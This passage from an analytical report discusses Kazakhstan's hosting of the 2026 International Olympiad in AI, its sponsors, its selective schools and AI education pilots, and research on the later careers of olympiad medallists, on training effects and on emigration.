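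### Who paid for the olympiad, and why

According to Astana Hub, the city of Astana and the ministries responsible for AI and for education supported IOAI 2026. The global partners were Google, Huawei, the robot maker Galbot, the computing company DeepInfra, three trading firms (IMC, Jane Street and HRT) and MBZUAI, the original host. The local partners were Kaspi.kz, Freedom Holding Corp., Documentolog, Higgsfield AI and Astana Hub.

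Nobody has published what the olympiad cost or how much each partner gave. The entry fees give a rough idea of the gap they had to fill. A first team paid 1,550 euros at the early rate for four students and a leader, or 310 euros a person. Spread over the six nights from 2 to 8 August, that is about 52 euros a day for a bed, meals and local transport, before anyone has paid for a hall, computers or graphics processors. If all 108 countries had paid the early fee and 12 had paid for a second team, the total would have been:

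108 × 1,550 + 12 × 3,000 = 203,400 euros

The actual sum depends on how many teams paid the higher late fees and how much help the 40 assisted countries received. Either way, the state and the sponsors probably paid most of the cost.

The sponsors' reasons are easier to find. Mikhail Lomtadze, who heads Kaspi.kz, told *Vremya* that the country's future depends on the success of talented young people. Bagdat Mussin, the president of CPFED, called business support a responsibility to society. Anuar Aimoldin, a member of the IOAI's Scientific Committee, said more directly that such events give companies a chance to get noticed by the world's strongest talents.

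Recruitment is the most convincing of these explanations, at least for the trading firms, which compete for people who are good at mathematics and programming and had several hundred of them in one building for a week. The students also gain from having employers interested in them. But when a Kazakh medallist takes a job in London or New York, the foreign firm gets a return on its spending and the Kazakh government presumably does not.

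Kazakhstan's clearest gain from hosting was visibility. The Times of Central Asia argues that the medals and the new training centres connect the event more closely to the country than a one-off technology showcase would have. The team's results were about as good as in Beijing, so hosting did not visibly improve them. Alem.ai held educational sessions with international experts on 6 August, but the contestants spent most of that day in the second medal round, so the sessions may have benefited local visitors more. No attendance figures are available.

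CPFED probably gained as well, because it now has staff who have run an AI contest with hundreds of contestants. It could use the same task-testing and judging methods at AI Olymp. A published breakdown of the costs would help the next country decide whether that experience is worth the money.

### The schools the team came from

Five of the eight team members attend Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools. The state founded this network in 2008 and named it after Nursultan Nazarbayev, then president. Children normally sit a competitive entrance exam in grade six and start in grade seven, and state grants cover tuition for most students. The schools teach in Kazakh, Russian and English, and most specialise either in physics and mathematics or in chemistry and biology.

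Three of the team came from the Taraz school, which teaches physics and mathematics. Sultanbi Isatai, who won gold in both Beijing and Astana, goes to the chemistry and biology school in Karaganda. This fits Mussin's remark during the olympiad, quoted by The Astana Times, that deep knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology remains as important as programming.

Students at these schools get used to reading technical English, which helps at an AI olympiad because most documentation for machine-learning libraries is in English. They also benefit from classmates who can keep up with them. The Taraz results suggest that somebody there is running a very good club, though no report names a teacher.

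The schools also select their students, so the medals those students win aren't a measure of how much the schools teach them. A child who comes top in a competitive exam at 12 would probably have done well at 16 in many other schools. To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, a researcher could compare children who just passed the entrance exam with those who just failed it, and count how many in each group later reach the AI Olymp final.

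The early exam also limits who benefits from a national selection. If AI Olymp still admits grades 9–12, its youngest entrants took the entrance exam about three years earlier. A village child whose parents had not heard of the exam, or who was not yet interested in mathematics at 12, can still enter AI Olymp for free from home, but will compete against students with years of better preparation.

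### AI lessons in ordinary schools

Most children in Kazakhstan will learn about AI in ordinary lessons. Pokidaev (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rolls Out AI Education From School to University* that the government planned to add AI content to existing digital literacy and computer science courses for the 2026–27 school year. More than 350,000 teachers have had training in using AI in education.

The government is also testing AI tools in small rural schools, of which Kazakhstan has more than 2,600. The pilot was due to start in ten schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions on 1 September, grow to 50 in November and add 300 more in January 2027. The full pilot of 500 schools would cover about 19% of small rural schools. Officials first checked internet speeds, computers and staffing. This was sensible, because a tool that needs a good connection would otherwise mostly help villages that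 already have one.

The pilot is for fourth-graders and covers mathematics, digital literacy, their native language and AI, so much of it uses AI to teach other subjects. A child can learn fractions from an AI tutor without learning how the tutor works. Similarly, any of the 350,000 teachers may be able to plan a lesson with a chatbot without being able to explain overfitting.

The pilot also cannot widen the pool for AI Olymp soon. A fourth-grader in autumn 2026 will reach ninth grade in autumn 2031, so these children could first enter the national olympiad in spring 2032. Getting more rural finalists in 2027 would require reaching teenagers who are already in secondary school.

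University students have built some tools for older pupils. One, AI-Mektep, finds gaps in a pupil's knowledge and is on trial in schools in the Kostanay region. Participants in a university preparation course also use it. About 80% of them finished the course successfully and showed they were ready for the national university entrance test, according to Казахстанская правда. Without a comparison with similar students who did not use the tool, this figure is weak evidence of its effect.

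### What becomes of olympiad medallists

The case for spending money on a few strong students depends largely on what they do later. The AI olympiad's first contestants competed in 2024, too recently to provide any evidence, so the best evidence comes from mathematics.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. It matched their names with databases of doctorates and of mathematical publications up to 2015. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics, and a third of those doctorates came from ten leading universities. One percent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field.

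Students with higher scores did better later. Comparing people from the same country and the same year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate and 2.6% more publications. A strong result is about ten points above a middling one, so the chance of a doctorate was about 10 percentage points higher. Scores on the hardest problems were the best predictor, which is useful to anyone who sets tasks for a national final.

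The most quoted result is that a gold medallist with a doctorate was 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than a doctoral graduate of a top-ten university. But only nine or ten of the 4,710, about 0.2%, won one. Although the gap is too wide to be pure luck, two or three different decisions by the prize committee would change the ratio considerably.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), a broader study of the science olympiads as a group, found that medallists account for 5% of major science prize winners and are ten times as likely to win such prizes as undergraduates from the world's top ten universities. A 2025 version puts these figures at roughly 10% and more than 20 times, according to *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026). The estimates doubled between versions, so they depend heavily on choices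 such as which prizes to count. In both versions, medallists win far more than their share of prizes, and at least nine in ten prize winners never had an olympiad medal.

The 2020 study also found that a student's country matters a great deal. Among participants with equal scores, those from poorer countries produced less mathematics later:

| Country's income group in 2000 | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
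|---|---|---|---|
| Upper middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Lower middle | 10 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Low | 15 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |

All differences are measured against participants from high-income countries, 26% of whom earned a doctorate. Kazakhstan has moved from lower-middle income in 2000 to upper-middle income now, so its current students may face a smaller disadvantage. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap in all countries would raise the publications of all olympiad participants by about 10%.

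The medallists who did not become mathematicians may have done other useful work. When the researchers looked up the jobs of 2,272 medallists, those from upper-middle-income countries were 8 percentage points more likely than those from rich countries to hold a university job outside mathematics. But medallists from poorer countries were not clearly more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

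### Whether the olympiad causes the success

A student who wins an olympiad medal at 17 and a prize at 40 might have won the prize without the medal, since the same ability, persistence and supportive parents could have produced both. Agarwal and Gaule accept this and use the olympiad score only as a measure of teenage problem-solving ability, whether it comes from talent or practice. Their data show that olympiads are good at finding people who will do well, but a ministry that pays for camps also needs to know whether the camps make a difference to the students who attend.

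Comparing students just above and just below a medal cutoff could show whether the medal itself helps them get into better universities. In Astana the student in 220th place probably won bronze and the student in 221st did not, though their scores must have been very close. If students just above the cutoff later get into much better universities than those just below it, the medal is probably the reason. This comparison would not measure the effect of the training, because both groups had it.

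Random assignment gives a better answer, and one large trial has used it. Agarwal and Gaule (2026) recruited 620 students from 44 countries through national olympiad organisations. They gave randomly chosen students places on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and gave the rest an equivalent e-book and a study plan. All the students could take the same exam about 20 weeks after the start, and each student in the top third would win $500.

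Students with a place on the course did better by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 56th percentile. That average includes the students who did very little, about half of the group. Only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end.

Because a draw decided who got a place, the researchers could also estimate the effect of actually doing the work. Each month of active participation was worth up to 0.16 standard deviations, and 18 weeks is about 4.1 months:

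4.1 × 0.16 ≈ 0.66

A student who completed the whole course would move from the middle to about the 75th percentile, assuming that the offer of a place helps only through the work students do on the course. A later test also suggests that the course helped. Among the 39 participants who went on to the International Mathematical Olympiad, those who had been offered the course did better on combinatorics problems but no better on other topics. The group is small, but general confidence is unlikely to explain an improvement only in the topic taught.

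So advanced training works for students who stick with it, even when the comparison group has good materials. However, the trial tested an online mathematics course and measured exam results, not careers. Kazakhstan's camps may hold students' attention better, because a student in a room with a coach and 11 rivals is less likely to lose focus than one alone with a laptop, but nobody has tested this.

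### Students who move abroad

Research on medallists' careers measures their contribution to the world, which may differ from their contribution to their country. Agarwal and Gaule assign each participant to the country they represented as a teenager. If a student competed for Kazakhstan and became a professor in Boston, all of their papers would count toward Kazakhstan. Two of Agarwal and Gaule's suggestions, scholarships and recruitment by top universities, could raise a country's figures in such a study while its best students leave.

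Emigration may still do some good at home. The Center for Global Development has published an argument that the chance to study abroad makes more young people invest in their skills early. Its evidence is that interest in preparatory courses rose after the launch of BIG, a scholarship programme for olympiad students. Interest in courses is weak evidence that students are learning more, and the people making the argument run the programme.

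The effect depends on how many more students train seriously because they could win places abroad, and on what share of all those who train leave for good. Nobody has published either number for Kazakhstan. Suppose 100 students would train seriously if they all had to stay, and 150 would if the best could win places abroad. If 30% of the 150 left for good, 105 would remain, slightly more than the original 100. If 40% left, 90 would remain. The country would break even if one in three left, before counting the benefits from those who return with better training or work from abroad with colleagues at home.

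Kazakhstan's experts cited by The Astana Times say that success will depend less on attracting talent than on keeping it and turning research into products. QAIRU could help keep some medallists, since it offers a three-year bachelor's degree in English and the government planned 308 state grants for its first students. Astana TV's *ML School Kazakhstan начала подготовку первых 32 специалистов по AI* (2026) describes a two-year programme that might also help, run by Yandex Qazaqstan, Astana Hub and Alem.ai. The programme accepted 32 of more than 800 applicants, or about 4%, half the share who reached the AI Olymp final.

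No public record shows where the 2025 medallists went to study. Four of them were back on the team in 2026, and the reports do not cover the other three after Beijing. Accounts of the 2026 medals mention the cash bonuses but no university places or study grants. In Russia, by contrast, success in the national AI olympiad helps with university admission.

CPFED could easily fill this gap, since only 12 different students have represented Kazakhstan in the last two years and one person could phone them all in an afternoon. Following up all 40 finalists from each year would be more useful, because it would show whether those who made the team did any better afterwards than those who narrowly missed it. The follow-up will take years. In mathematics, 90% of the olympiad participants who earned a doctorate did so within 13 years of their last contest, and for the Astana team that period would end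 in 2039.

### Elite training and broad teaching

The best argument for elite training is that it can work quickly with students the organisers have already found. The 2026 trial shows gains in less than five months, and the career studies show that a few such students go on to do a large share of important research. Training twelve candidates also takes only one room and a few good coaches.

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers with a stake in the results. Agarwal and Gaule co-founded Global Talent Fund, the non-profit that ran the trial. They registered their plan in advance and openly reported the poor engagement, which counts in their favour, but an independent trial would still be useful.

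Their own results are also a good reason to teach broadly. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of participants in the mathematical olympiad and 64% of gold medallists. It seems very unlikely that ability is distributed in the same way, so many children who could have won medals probably never entered a contest. Calaway, who collected data with help from mathematics teachers across the United States, finds many exceptional students without mentors even there and concludes that modest investments could reach them.

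Offering elite training is not enough to find these children. In the trial, students gained more if they started out stronger, lived in capital cities or came from countries with a strong tradition of advanced mathematics. Opening the same course to everyone could therefore widen the gap between students in Almaty and those in a Kyzylorda village, even if the village students also learn something.

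Kazakhstan has published almost nothing about what its broad teaching achieves. A certificate shows only that a student finished a course. Kazakhstan would learn much more by giving a random sample of AI-Sana students a short practical test before and after the programme, and giving the same test to students still waiting to start.

The IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025) argues that support for gifted students can complement universal education. The two aims are compatible, but they still compete for coaches' time and ministry funding. The article recommends outreach to marginalised areas and remote mentoring, which are broader than a national camp but narrower than lessons for everyone.

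The 28 AI Olymp finalists who missed the shortlist in April would suit this, and no report mentions any further training for them. CPFED could stream the camp's lectures to all 28 and mark their exercises. If they behaved like the students in the trial, about half would do very little and only four would finish. Four more well-prepared students would still be worth having, as they would equal half a national team. A weekly call from a coach might keep a few of the others from dropping out.
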